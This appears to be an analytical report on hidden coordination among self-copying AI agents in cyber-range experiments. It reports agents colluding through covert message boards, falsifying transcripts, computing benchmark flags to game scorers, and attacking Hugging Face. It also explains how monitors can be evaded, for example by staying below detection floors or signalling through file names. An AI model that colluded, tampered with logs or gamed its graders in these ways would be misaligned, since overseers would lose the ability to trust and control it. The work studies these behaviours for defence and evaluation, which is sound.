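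- Whether the agents' wording differs from what is normal in that setting.
- Whether there are patterns in when the agents act.
- Whether there are patterns in which tools they use, and how.

The detector then combines these measurements into one score. To set the alarm threshold, the operator runs the detector on groups of agents that have no reason to collude and picks a score that only 1%, or only 0.1%, of those groups would exceed. This fixes the false alarm rate in advance.

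Ghanem also wants to test the detector against an opponent that knows how it works and keeps changing its behaviour to avoid detection. This is sensible, because a detector that does well against one fixed way of signalling may do badly as soon as the agents switch to another.

The paper has no measured results yet, and Ghanem labels the numbers in its tables as illustrative placeholders. In these made-up figures, the detector catches 95% of collusion at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% when the agents never change their method. That falls to 29% after eight rounds of adaptation, and to 5% if the agents also have unrestricted use of tools. The detector's actual sensitivity is still unknown, and these figures are not evidence of it.

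### The rate below which detection fails

The paper's mathematical argument does not depend on the placeholders. Let α be the rate of false alarms. Let ε be the relative entropy between normal behaviour and colluding behaviour, a standard measure of how different two patterns of data are. It is zero when they are statistically identical. Then, for any detector that sees only this behaviour,

detection rate ≤ α + √(ε/2)

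If colluding agents look exactly like innocent ones, ε is zero and the detector does no better than chance, meaning it flags colluding agents no more often than innocent ones. If ε is 0.005 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of collusion (0.01 + √0.0025), however it is designed.

Incomplete records lower the ceiling further. If the detector receives only a fraction ρ of the colluding agents' messages, and the messages are independent in a certain technical sense, ε in the formula becomes ρε. If it receives half the messages, the ceiling in the example drops from 6% to about 4.5%.

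Agents generally have to depart further from normal behaviour to send more information. Ghanem argues from this that there must be some rate of communication below which no black-box detector beats chance. He expects this rate to be roughly one bit (the answer to a single yes-or-no question) per round when the agents have no tools.

The figure of one bit is only a projection, and it doesn't fit well with the rest of the paper. In the placeholder results, agents that lack unrestricted tools and send half a bit per round are still caught 29% of the time, far above the 0.1% expected by chance. Ghanem also writes that giving agents tools would lower the floor. By the paper's definition, tools should raise the floor, since agents with more ways to signal could send more information before a detector had any chance of catching them.

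The limit on detection also depends on how long somebody watches. If the rounds are independent, their relative entropies add up. If each round contributes 0.0001, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 0.7 percentage points after one round, 7 points after 100 rounds, and 22 points after 1,000. A real detector may not reach these limits, but agents that leave even a slight trace each round become easier to catch as the evidence accumulates. Only agents that leave no trace at all can stay hidden indefinitely. Ghanem similarly suggests that detectors should pool evidence across sessions instead of starting afresh each time.

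In a spread experiment, one bit per round could be quite useful to the agents, because it is enough for one replica to tell another whether a host is worth attacking. A floor near that level would therefore matter if further work confirmed it.

But the people who run a cyber range can see much more than Ghanem's detector can. They control every agent and can read its written reasoning. If they use an openly downloadable model, they can also examine the activity inside it. In the one large case on record, the OpenAI agents were far above the detection floor, posting more than 500 messages and files an hour in a form that people could read. For now, testers are more likely to miss coordination because they aren't looking for it or don't act on what they see than because it is mathematically undetectable.

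### Coordinating with no message at all

Agents can also coordinate without passing any information to each other, which is called tacit coordination. Each agent picks the option it expects the others to pick, as the two friends did when they both walked to the station clock. Game theorists call such an option a focal point, or a Schelling point after the economist Thomas Schelling.

Copies of one model should be good at coordinating unnoticed, because the same training gives them similar ideas about what is obvious. Dineen and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to match four values to four descriptions of the weather. Without any contact, the copies favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. This kind of agreement is not always reliable. Copies agreed completely about compass directions when asked separately, but their performance was well short of perfect when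 they first had to rely on that agreement in a joint task.

There is a simple way to measure it. Ask n agents to choose separately, and let mₐ be the number that choose option a. The coordination index is the chance that two agents picked at random from the group made the same choice:

CI = Σ mₐ(mₐ − 1) / n(n − 1)

Suppose ten replicas each choose a folder for their notes, and seven choose one folder while three choose another. The index, which is the share of pairs that made the same choice, is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9), or 53%. If they had chosen at random from ten folders, it would be about 10%. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) used this index and found that separate agents often choose the same broad approach to a problem but seldom agree on every detail.

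Two replicas are coordinating only if each acts partly on what it expects the other to do. If both try the default password first, they have probably done what each would have done on its own. Matching choices can also waste effort, because if ten replicas all pick the same obvious target, nine of them may add nothing. Guan and colleagues' worm needed a reservation service to avoid this duplication.

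Tacit agreement helps most when agents need somewhere to meet. For example, the agent that wrote the first note at OpenAI, on 12 May, had received no message and could not be sure that anyone would read its own. It guessed that other agents might look in the same store, and they did. Testers could have found the messages from then on, but the channel began with that guess.

Training can make such guesses more accurate. When OpenAI reviewed its research model's training, it found that agents had sometimes come across notes in shared services and inferred that there were other agents to work with. The training then rewarded some of this behaviour. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks this probably made the package store a more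 obvious place to leave messages in July.

Even a statistical detector may miss tacit coordination. The main signal in Ghanem's design is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. If two replicas both choose option A in every run, their mutual information is zero even though they always agree, because neither choice varies and so seeing one doesn't help to predict the other.

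Testers can look for tacit coordination, in which agents coordinate without communicating, by putting copies of the agent on networks that have no connection to each other. If those copies make matching choices as often as copies on a shared network do, the model itself explains the agreement without any communication channel. Closing channels would not remove this kind of coordination, because the agents would bring the same expectations to any network they reached.

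## When does a missed channel make the result too low, and when too high?

If researchers count hosts by inspecting them, a missed channel does not by itself make the count too low, because the count already reflects any help the agents gave each other. For example, if a hidden exchange of passwords let the agents take four extra hosts, those hosts run replicas, and researchers find them when they inspect. The fact that nobody can watch every channel therefore doesn't make the count a lower bound, though it can still make conclusions drawn from the count too low.

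Suppose agents take 20 hosts, and the researchers know that the agents shared passwords through a store. The researchers estimate that sharing accounts for 6 of the 20 hosts and credit the other 14 to agents working alone. In fact, the agents also left hints for each other in file names, which accounts for another 4 hosts, so working alone they would have taken only 10. (These numbers are invented, and real contributions may not add up so neatly.)

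The researchers' total is correct. Their figure for agents working alone is too high, at 14 instead of 10, and their figure for what coordination added is too low, at 6 instead of 10. The missed channel causes both errors, so whether it makes the result too high or too low depends on which figure is meant.

### Replicas that nobody counted

A count is too low if it omits some replicas. Guan and colleagues' totals, for example, leave out any replica missing from the agents' logs. Agents that falsify their logs independently might hide only a few hosts from the count, but with a hidden channel, one agent can pass its method to all the others, and the count could miss many more.

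Agents on the message board at OpenAI worked out how to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, and they posted the tool for others to use. METR found signs of this in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case it saw was a small test. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but METR found altered outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had supplied. The two may be describing different logs. Either way, falsified logs can lower a count that requires a log entry, but not one that relies on inspection alone.

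Even a correct count of replicas may not show how easily agents could come back. In the worm study, one overlooked agent that still held the passwords was enough to restart the spread. No surviving agent was needed at OpenAI, where on 19 July agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used these to create a new administrator login. An inspector looking for running agents in the store just before this could have found none, even though the files were still there for the next agent to use.

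### A defence that closes one channel

In the invented example, a defender who removes the password store expects the agents to take 14 hosts instead of 20. If the agents start passing passwords through file names, they may still take nearly 20. The defender, who assumed the store was the only channel, would then have overestimated the defence and underestimated the remaining risk.

Agents can find a replacement channel quickly, as they did after OpenAI rebuilt its package store. The rebuild on 6 July wiped the old messages. The first agents in METR's records started work at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and by 17:00 the next day some were exchanging messages through the new store. Another agent, which didn't know about those messages, then set up the much larger second board.

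Agents could communicate through the same store in several other ways. For instance, they wrote messages in the property fields of stored items and requested web pages with made-up names, which the store saved where others could read them. When responders shut the messaging down on 20 July, they disabled 311 repositories within the store.

Testing a defence is safer than calculating its effect from an explanation of how the agents cooperate, because a test that lasts long enough captures any switch to another channel. A 12-hour trial of the rebuilt store would probably have recorded no messages, while a two-day trial would have recorded more than a thousand. These agents may have been unusually quick to switch, since OpenAI had trained their model while the first board was in use. A model without that experience might take longer to find a new channel, or might never look for one.

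### Agents that hold back

Agents that suspect a test might choose not to spread. The host count would be accurate for the test but too low as a forecast of what the agents would do elsewhere. If agents held back completely in a quarter of runs and the average over all runs was 15 hosts, the other runs would average 20.

A hidden channel could make this much worse, because one suspicious agent could warn the rest. Suppose each of 20 replicas has a 5% chance of working out that it is in a test. If they can't communicate, on average one replica holds back and the other 19 carry on. If one suspicious replica can persuade all the others to stop, the chance that the whole group stops is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This assumes that the replicas become suspicious independently, which copies of one model may not do. Here the channel reduces the number of hosts taken, because the agents use it to agree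 not to spread.

The ExploitGym runs at OpenAI provide related evidence, although those agents were not hiding their abilities. They had read the paper describing the benchmark and wrongly concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. This belief spread on the board. The agent that founded the board passed it to the agent that became the main organiser, and large numbers of agents then spent days looking for ways to fool a check that did not exist.

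So agents' beliefs about a test can travel through a channel the testers don't know about, and can change what the agents do. The case doesn't show that agents would use such a channel to appear weaker than they are. These agents wanted a higher score, and METR found that whenever they explained their interest in tampering with transcripts, they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than a human reader.

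### When help looks like skill

The same ExploitGym runs also give the clearest example of an error in the opposite direction. Each task hides a flag, a secret string that an agent should be able to read only after breaking into the target. Within an hour of the board's founding, an agent posted that the flags were probably computed from each task's details using a default key. Another agent then captured a real flag and confirmed that it matched the computed one. From then on, any agent on the board could produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything.

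As METR understands it, the scorer in use did not review transcripts, so it would have accepted these flags. A model that could honestly solve 40% of the tasks, for example, could have scored 100%. Hundreds of separate agents would have received credit for a skill none had shown, because one of them had worked out a formula.

The actual inflation may have been much smaller. Many agents thought submitting a computed flag would get them disqualified, and a large share of those on the board stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably before they could submit anything. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the roughly 1,200 on the board made up at most 6% of the runs. Even if all of them had submitted computed flags and would otherwise have failed, the overall pass rate would have risen by at most six percentage points.

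But an average over all runs could hide a larger effect on the results that matter most. The internal research model powered most of the agents on the board, so its score could have risen by more than six points. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed there were ones that no model had ever solved, and a false success on one of those would look like a new capability. OpenAI needs to check what happened to these scores before anyone relies on them. The check has to establish how each agent got its flag, because a computed flag is identical to a captured one.

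OpenAI's published ExploitGym scores for its GPT-5.6 models are probably more reliable. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) counts a success only if the agent retrieves the flag and a second AI agent, acting as judge, confirms that the first agent exploited the intended flaw. That rule should exclude computed flags. The card is dated 9 July, so most of the July runs came too late to affect it. However, agents were already using the first message board during ExploitGym runs in late June, so OpenAI should check whether any of the runs behind the published scores took place while that board was open.

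### What a judge can and cannot catch

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduced the judge for a different reason. It reported that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but passed the judge on only 120 tasks, while Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags and passed on 157. In most of the failed cases the paper describes, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close to the intended one and exploited that instead.

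Those agents were skilled at breaking in, and Wang and colleagues treat the gap as an important finding. Because a worm can use any flaw that works, 210 is arguably the more relevant number for predicting GPT-5.5's spread, even though it is too high as a measure of how often the model can exploit a particular flaw. Computed flags would not be evidence of either ability.

Wang and colleagues tested their judges on 58 transcripts labelled by human experts. A judge running on GPT-5.5 matched the experts' labels on all 58, and one running on Claude Opus 4.6 matched them on 56. This is good evidence that the judges can detect whether an exploit uses the intended flaw. It is little evidence about whether they would detect that another agent had supplied the exploit, because the experts weren't labelling that. METR found that some agents with identical tasks formed teams, sometimes to cheat and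 sometimes to solve the task properly. An agent that submitted a teammate's genuine exploit might well pass the judges' check.

In the main two-hour runs, GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks, and all the tested models together solved about 190. If GPT-5.5's agents had been able to copy working exploits from the other models' agents, the model's score could have risen by more than half without any change in its own skill.

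An agent can also get help from another company's agent. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while working on one of AISI's cyber ranges, reused a GitHub access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Sol used the token to check whether a system inside the range was contacting GitHub, so the help may have been minor. But even if a tester keeps one model's agents apart, the result may still include help from another company's agents.

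Coordination can also make an individual agent look worse. METR describes one agent that had a very large budget left but agreed to end its run early, as an experiment for the group, after others urged it to. Many of the agents that ran such experiments believed their own tasks were already lost, so it's unclear how many successes they gave up. In a spread experiment, a replica might similarly use up its own attempt testing whether a risky attack works. The success rate per attempt would fall while the number of hosts taken rose.

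Discarding the affected runs can leave too little data. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model could handle. After METR dropped the attempts in which the model had cheated, it had no data for several of the informative long tasks. It estimated 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and did not consider the figure robust.

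It is better to design the test so that fewer runs need discarding. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a newer benchmark, gives each task instance a fresh secret flag, restricts outside access, and checks both whether the submitted flag matches and how the agent obtained it. These measures would make a general formula for flags much harder to find or use, but they would not necessarily reveal two agents exchanging honest advice.

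### Carrying a result to a larger network

In its contribution to the GPT-5.6 card, AISI cautions that its test environments are materially simpler and smaller than real company networks. Anyone applying the results to a larger network therefore has to extrapolate, and a missed channel can affect the extrapolation even when the original count is completely accurate.

Imagine a fixed team of agents that has to visit every host on a 33-host network. Every visit takes the same time, the team works at a constant pace, and every host is reachable. If the agents divide the list between them, they need 33 visits. If they choose a host at random each time, including hosts that somebody has already visited, they waste many visits near the end. When only one host is left, a random visit finds it one time in 33, so finding it takes 33 visits on average. For a network of n hosts, the average total is

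n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For 33 hosts, this comes to about 135 visits.

Now suppose the agents secretly divide the list and finish in one hour. An analyst who sees only the finishing time and assumes they chose at random concludes that the team made 135 visits, when it made 33, and so overestimates each agent's speed by a factor of about 4.1.

The analyst then uses that speed to predict how long the same team would need for 10,000 hosts. Agents that choose hosts at random now need about 9.8 visits per host, compared with 4.1 on the small network, because on a larger network they return more often to hosts that others have already visited.

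| For 10,000 hosts | Visits needed | Actual or assumed visits per hour | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's prediction | 97,900 | 135 | 30 days |
| What happens if the agents still divide the list | 10,000 | 33 | 13 days |
| What happens if they can no longer divide it | 97,900 | 33 | 124 days |

If the division of labour holds at the larger size, the analyst has predicted a spread about 2.4 times too slow. The analyst overestimates the agents' speed, but this only partly offsets missing how well they are organised. If the division breaks down completely, perhaps because the agents can't share a list across 10,000 hosts, the prediction is about 4.1 times too fast. The prediction is right if the agents average 2.4 visits per host on the large network, too slow if they need fewer, and too fast if they need more.

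If an analyst misses coordination, the result can be too low or too high, depending on whether that coordination would still work at the larger size. The exact ratios depend on the simplifications. In a real outbreak, the number of agents would grow as they took more hosts, some attacks would fail, and few agents would choose their targets completely at random.

The analyst could have avoided the mistake by checking the order of visits as well as the finishing time. With random choice, the first 33 visits would reach only about 21 different hosts, and about 12 would be repeats. Ten visits without a repeat would mean little, since that happens by chance about 22% of the time, but twenty would happen only about once in 1,700 tries. Unusually few repeats would reveal some coordination, even if nobody found a message.

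Few repeat visits can have explanations other than hidden coordination, and these need to be ruled out first. A single agent that remembers where it has been will avoid repeats on its own, so the comparison has to be between different agents' visits. The network's layout might also steer agents towards different hosts. If the researchers built in a way to divide the work, as Guan and colleagues did with their reservation service, they should expect few repeats. Returning to a host after a failed attack isn't wasted effort, so the informative repeats are visits to hosts that another replica already controls.

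### Which way the error runs

| Question asked | Effect of a missed channel on the answer |
|---|---|
| How many hosts did the agents take in this test? | None, if researchers inspected every host and counted what they found. Too low if agents used the channel to help each other hide replicas from the count. |
| How capable is one agent working alone? | Usually too high, because the agent's results include help from others. Too low if agents gave up their own chances to help the group. |
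| How much did coordination add? | Too low, if the hidden coordination helped. |
| How many benchmark tasks can the model solve? | Too high, if agents shared answers and the scorer accepted them. |
| How quickly would the agents spread on a larger network? | Too slow if they can still divide the work at that size. Too fast if they can't. |
| How much risk remains after defenders close the known channel? | Too low, if the agents can switch to another one. |
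| How far would the agents spread if they didn't suspect a test? | Too low, if one agent's suspicion led others to hold back. |

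## Does a range make coordination easier than it would be outside?

Most of the ranges researchers have used so far probably make coordination easier than it would be outside, because the agents can reach a shared service from the start and nobody deletes what they leave for each other. But a closed range also cuts agents off from the public websites they have used to share material. Some conditions that look artificial would also hold for a real worm, because a worm consists of copies with the same goal wherever it runs.

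### A place to leave messages

To exchange information, two replicas need somewhere they can both reach. The builders of a range often provide a shared package store, and Guan and colleagues also gave their worm a password store. Replicas scattered across several companies would probably share neither.

Agents need very little access to turn such a service into a channel. After agents at OpenAI lost their shared login to the package store, they could still exchange messages because, as METR explains, permission to install packages was enough. The store did not keep its users' activity separate, so even before anyone left a message, agents could see what others had been downloading.

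But this store was commercial software, so a worm might have the same channel inside a company that runs the same product. A range result with a shared store therefore overestimates spread between companies, but not necessarily within one company.

Putting several agents on one machine is harder to justify. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack networks while other AI agents defended them. In one experiment, the attacker and the defender worked from the same management machine. The attacker found the defender's instructions, which included administrator passwords for all the machines the defender was protecting, and used them to get past its defences. The researchers then moved the two agents onto separate machines.

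An intruder in a real company would rarely start on the machine that holds the defender's passwords. These agents were opponents, so they weren't coordinating, but two attackers on the same machine could read each other's files just as easily.

Separating the agents did not stop every leak. In another run, the defender changed the network's passwords, and the monitoring system recorded the commands, including a new administrator password. The defender had left the factory password on the monitoring system, so the attacker logged in, found the new password in the records and used it to take over the company's central accounts. A real security team could make the same mistake, so this leak is no reason to discount the result.

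### Many copies of one model

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in batches over several days, so there was usually another agent running that could read and answer a message. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply when a large share of the runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified. METR thinks the attack's lack of useful results also contributed to the drop.

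Launching thousands of agents together makes early coordination easier than it would be for a worm, which starts as one agent and has to capture machines to multiply. Giving the agents the same model and goal adds no such advantage, because a worm passes both on to its copies. In the chain of rented machines, Air and colleagues had each agent forward its original prompt to the next copy.

Agents that can communicate don't always do better. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared three arrangements on a practice network of 15 machines that held 27 flags. A single Claude Opus 4.6 agent captured 14 flags in its best run, as did a group of agents working separately. A team with a shared channel captured 19, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of those captures. Comparing only the best runs could easily hide a modest benefit from communication. The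 researchers still chose the team arrangement for their larger ranges, citing its performance in earlier sessions.

### Small networks with few barriers

Replicas on a small network are more likely to come across each other's traces by accident. Suppose one replica leaves a note on a single host, and another searches five hosts at random. It finds the note 15% of the time on a network of 33 hosts, but only 0.05% of the time on a network of 10,000. On the larger network, the replicas would need an obvious place to leave and look for notes.

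Guan and colleagues' network was also flat, meaning every host could reach every other. Barriers between parts of a network can stop an attack. On a 30-host network in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the attacker took 20 flags but never reached the ten database machines, because it didn't find the one service that led to them.

Barriers make it harder for replicas to communicate, but they also make a message more useful. On another of these ranges, agents cracked an administrator password that opened six hosts they had been unable to enter. One message containing that password would have given any replica that lacked it access to all six. On a flat network, each replica can examine every host for itself and has less to learn from the others.

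So replicas take over more hosts on a flat network, but the flat network could make coordination appear to contribute either more or less than it would elsewhere. This depends largely on whether a replica already holds a machine that can relay messages across a barrier.

### The same weakness on many hosts

On the 30-host network, all ten web servers had the same flaw, and the attacker could use the same default password to gain full control of each one. An agent that worked out how to take over one server could therefore take over the rest, or tell other agents how.

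Agents can benefit greatly from sharing methods. Suppose ten agents each attack a different server and get two tries. A try succeeds one time in five if the agent works out its own method, and nine times in ten if it already has one that works. Without communication, the agents take 3.6 servers on average. If all the servers have the same flaw, and any agent that succeeds on its first try shares its method, they take 8.4 on average. If every server has a different flaw, a shared method is useless and the average stays at 3.6.

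Planting a weakness on every host inflates the total. Repeating the same weakness is more realistic, since companies often set up many machines from one template. A range whose flaws vary more than a real company's would understate how much the agents could gain by sharing.

### An active defender

The lack of a defender probably inflates range results more than any of these features. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same networks with and without AI defenders, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker throughout. Some defenders also ran on Opus 4.6, and others on a smaller model, alias2-mini.

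| Network | Defence | What the attacker took |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hosts | None | 6 of 6 flags |
| 6 hosts | One agent on one web server | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 hosts | An agent on every host, or one agent controlling them all | 0 flags |
| 30 hosts | None | 20 of 30 flags |
| 30 hosts | One agent on one host | 18 to 21 of 30 flags |
| 30 hosts | An agent on every host, or one agent controlling them all | 0 flags |
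| Company range | None | 11 of 13 hosts in about 4 hours |
| Company range | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 hosts in about 12 hours |
| Company range | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 hosts in under 5 hours |
| Range with two organisations | None | 16 hosts in about 48 hours, over several sessions |
| Range with two organisations | Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini | 0 hosts |

When one agent guarded one host, the attacker still captured 60% to 70% of the flags, and alias2-mini saved no hosts on the company range. The researchers' summary, that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, is therefore too favourable to the defenders.

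The zeros also need careful interpretation. On the 30-host network, the defenders blocked incoming traffic by default on every machine, which made all the servers unreachable. A company that did this to its public website would lock out its customers. On the range with two organisations, alias2-mini put its firewall rules on the wrong machine, and the attacker failed mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

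On the two larger ranges, the defenders started 30 minutes early and had administrator passwords and a full description of the network. Each result with a defender on those ranges comes from a single run. The attackers were also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and the researchers think this made the defenders look better at detection than they were.

These experiments show how a defender affects break-ins, but provide less evidence about coordination. On the larger ranges, the attacking agents communicated through their own software, away from the machines that the defender controlled, so the defender could not cut them off from each other. A worm's replicas, however, run on the machines they capture. Wiping one of those machines removes a replica and any notes stored there, and wiping a shared server may also remove a communication channel. For this reason, a range without a defender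 probably overstates coordination, though nobody has measured by how much.

### How a simulator reaches 13,000 replicas

Palisade's public simulator applies these favourable conditions to the whole internet. It uses the success rates and copying times from Palisade's tests and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. According to The Decoder, Opus produces 13,000 replicas within twelve hours in the simulation. The researchers stress that this is an upper limit, not a realistic baseline.

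A simple calculation gives almost the same number. If every agent attempts one copy per round and succeeds with probability p, then after r rounds the average number of agents, including the original, is

(1 + p)^r

Twelve hours allows 16 rounds of copying at 45 minutes each, the middle of the range of times in Palisade's tests. If every copy tries to make another in each round and succeeds 81% of the time, as Opus 4.6 did, one copy becomes 1.81^16, or about 13,300. The simulator may work differently in detail, but the calculation shows how much the total depends on each assumption.

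| Assumption changed | Agents after 12 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 13,300 |
| Each copy takes 60 minutes | 1,240 |
| Half of all attempts find no suitable machine | 230 |
| Nine in ten attempts find no suitable machine | 3 or 4 |
| The copies succeed only 19% of the time | 66 |

The last row, with one Opus agent and a growing number of Qwen copies, is closest to what Palisade tested. The figure of 13,000 holds only if every copy is as capable as Opus.

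The limit is an upper bound only for agents that copy themselves at the assumed speed. If each copy took 30 minutes, the formula would give about 1.5 million.

The simulator also leaves out the main problem that coordination would solve, which is replicas wasting time on the same machine. Its targets are unlimited, so two replicas never overlap and behave as if they had already divided the internet between them, without exchanging messages. The figure of 13,000 therefore can't show how much more dangerous coordination would make a worm.

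Another way to estimate real damage from laboratory results is to ask experts. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* asked them to suppose that the relevant AI capability was widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The sample was small and the experts had only fragmentary evidence, but unlike the simulator, they could take defences into account.

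### Meeting places on the public internet

Agents outside a range would still have places to leave messages, because many internet services let anyone post. During the July attack, OpenAI's agents used several. According to OpenAI, they sent commands to compromised Hugging Face machines through a public dataset and collected the results there. A separate run then read some of those results without accessing the machines itself. Other agents posted stolen material on public pages in encrypted form, and separate runs later downloaded and decrypted it.

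But the agents did most of their organising on the board inside OpenAI, where they also shared the Hugging Face logins they had found. The incident shows that public services can carry material between agents, but not that 700 agents could have organised an attack using them alone. The UK AI Security Institute's July runs provide better evidence that agents can find each other in public, though on a far smaller scale. In those runs, later agents found and used messages that another agent had left on GitHub.

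Copies of one model would also keep their habits outside a range. OpenAI thinks its agents' habit of improvising channels came from training with an official collaboration tool, which taught them that working with other agents is useful. A copy running on a stolen machine would have had the same training.

Those habits depend on the instructions and software around the model. When OpenAI tested its models on ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure could be more than 100 times lower. That test measured break-ins, not messages, so the habit of leaving notes may be harder to reduce. But someone who deliberately released a worm would write instructions that encouraged cooperation.

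A closed range can also make agents look weaker than they are. Agents inside it can't leave messages on public sites, find stolen logins on the open web, or learn from other companies' agents. In Palisade's tests, some agents downloaded the model's files from Hugging Face, which a fully sealed range would have prevented. Time limits have a similar effect. The smaller networks in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* ran for only 60 minutes, which gave agents little time to find each other, let alone organise.

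### Owners who can close a channel

The owner of a public service can shut agents out. Hugging Face did this on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents. METR's reading of the transcripts supports that date. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions and ends at 14:14 UTC that day. By OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran a command on a Hugging Face machine at 16:07 on 11 July, so they had about 46 hours before they were shut out.

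OpenAI says the agents also tried various attacks that failed. Failed attacks can still set off alarms, and on the internet the people who receive those alarms have good reason to respond. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection largely to the company's own AI. SecurityBrief UK describes a system that uses language models to sort security alerts and that exposed the intrusion by connecting them.

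The system was slow to make that connection. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that alerts should have had a higher priority and were never pieced together during the attack. Still, Hugging Face cut the agents off about two days after the first command, whereas the second message board ran inside OpenAI from 8 to 20 July.

Agents shut out of one service can still use others. From 9 to 13 July, agents also stored files and stolen logins in somebody else's account at a company that OpenAI doesn't name. OpenAI began removing the files from that account only after its own alert on 19 July. No one can tell how well the agents would have recovered from losing Hugging Face, because so many runs had already ended on 12 July.

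The incident suggests that agents outside a range can find places to communicate but may struggle to keep them. How much this matters depends on how quickly owners close a channel and how quickly agents replace it. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store, some agents were exchanging messages again within about 20 hours of starting work. If agents always needed 20 hours to set up a new channel, and owners always took 46 hours to close it, the agents could communicate about 70% of the time. If owners took two hours, that would fall to 9%. On a range where nobody closes channels, the agents can keep their first one until the test ends.

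## If no hidden coordination is found, how much can be ruled out?

If researchers search 15 runs of a spread experiment and find no hidden coordination, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in more than 18.1% of runs, assuming they never miss it. If they catch it only half the time, the limit rises to 36.2%. If they catch it less than about 18% of the time, they can't rule out any rate, even hidden coordination in every run.

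Guan and colleagues ran their worm 15 times, but they don't report searching for hidden coordination, so these limits don't apply to their study.

Vets have worked on the same problem for about four decades. Countries that trade livestock have to show that their herds are free of a disease after testing only some of the animals, with a test that sometimes fails. In *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*, Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". Much of the mathematics also applies to AI agents, although some of its assumptions fit them badly.

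### Counting clean runs

Suppose hidden coordination occurs in a fraction p of runs, the runs are independent, and researchers always catch it. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 10%, researchers would get 15 clean runs about 21% of the time, so the result would be unremarkable. If p were 20%, they would get it only 3.5% of the time. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

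(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 runs, this gives 18.1%. In 1983, Hanley and Lippman-Hand popularised the shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disaster with a new procedure, provided they had more than 30 patients. For 15 runs, the shortcut gives 20%, which is slightly too high.

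Real searches miss things. If the sensitivity is s, researchers flag a run with probability s × p instead of p, and the limit becomes

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

In *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, Cameron and Baldock (1998) worked out a more general version for animal testing. They objected that most earlier surveys had assumed a perfect test, an unlimited population, or both.

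| Clean runs | Limit if the search catches every case | Limit if it catches half | Limit if it catches a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% | 36.2% | 90.5% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19.0% | 47.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 9.9% | 24.8% |
| 119 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 12.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

With 15 runs and a sensitivity below about 0.18, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so the search can't rule out any rate of coordination. For example, a search that catches one case in ten would find nothing in all 15 runs 21% of the time, even if the agents coordinated in every run.

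Researchers need 119 runs with no detected coordination to rule out a rate of 5% if their search has a sensitivity of one half. Guan and colleagues ran 15 networks at once for a week, so the same equipment would need eight weeks. If the sensitivity were one fifth, it would need 20 weeks. A team with a poor search may therefore benefit more from improving it than from adding runs.

The US agriculture department's animal health agency, APHIS, plans its testing in much the same way. According to its *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, detecting a disease that affects 10% of a large herd requires testing 33 animals if the test has a sensitivity of 86%. The formula above gives 33.3. APHIS uses Cannon's 2001 equation, which also adjusts for small herds.

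The sensitivity in the formula is the chance of flagging a run in which agents coordinated, which can be very different from the chance of recognising one message. Suppose reviewers have a separate 1-in-20 chance of recognising each message. They would flag 92% of runs containing 50 messages, but only 5% of runs containing one. Fifteen clean runs would then limit 50-message coordination to about 20% of runs and put no limit on single-message coordination, even though one message can carry a password. The 92% is optimistic, because reviewers who don't realise that agents can write messages in folder names will miss all 50 if they are written there.

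Researchers also have to investigate every alarm and find nothing real before they call a run "clean". When METR searched the OpenAI transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, it got ten hits, but only three to six were genuine. If researchers can't tell which alarms are false, they can use a version of Cameron and Baldock's method that allows a certain number of positives before they conclude that the disease, or in this case coordination, is present.

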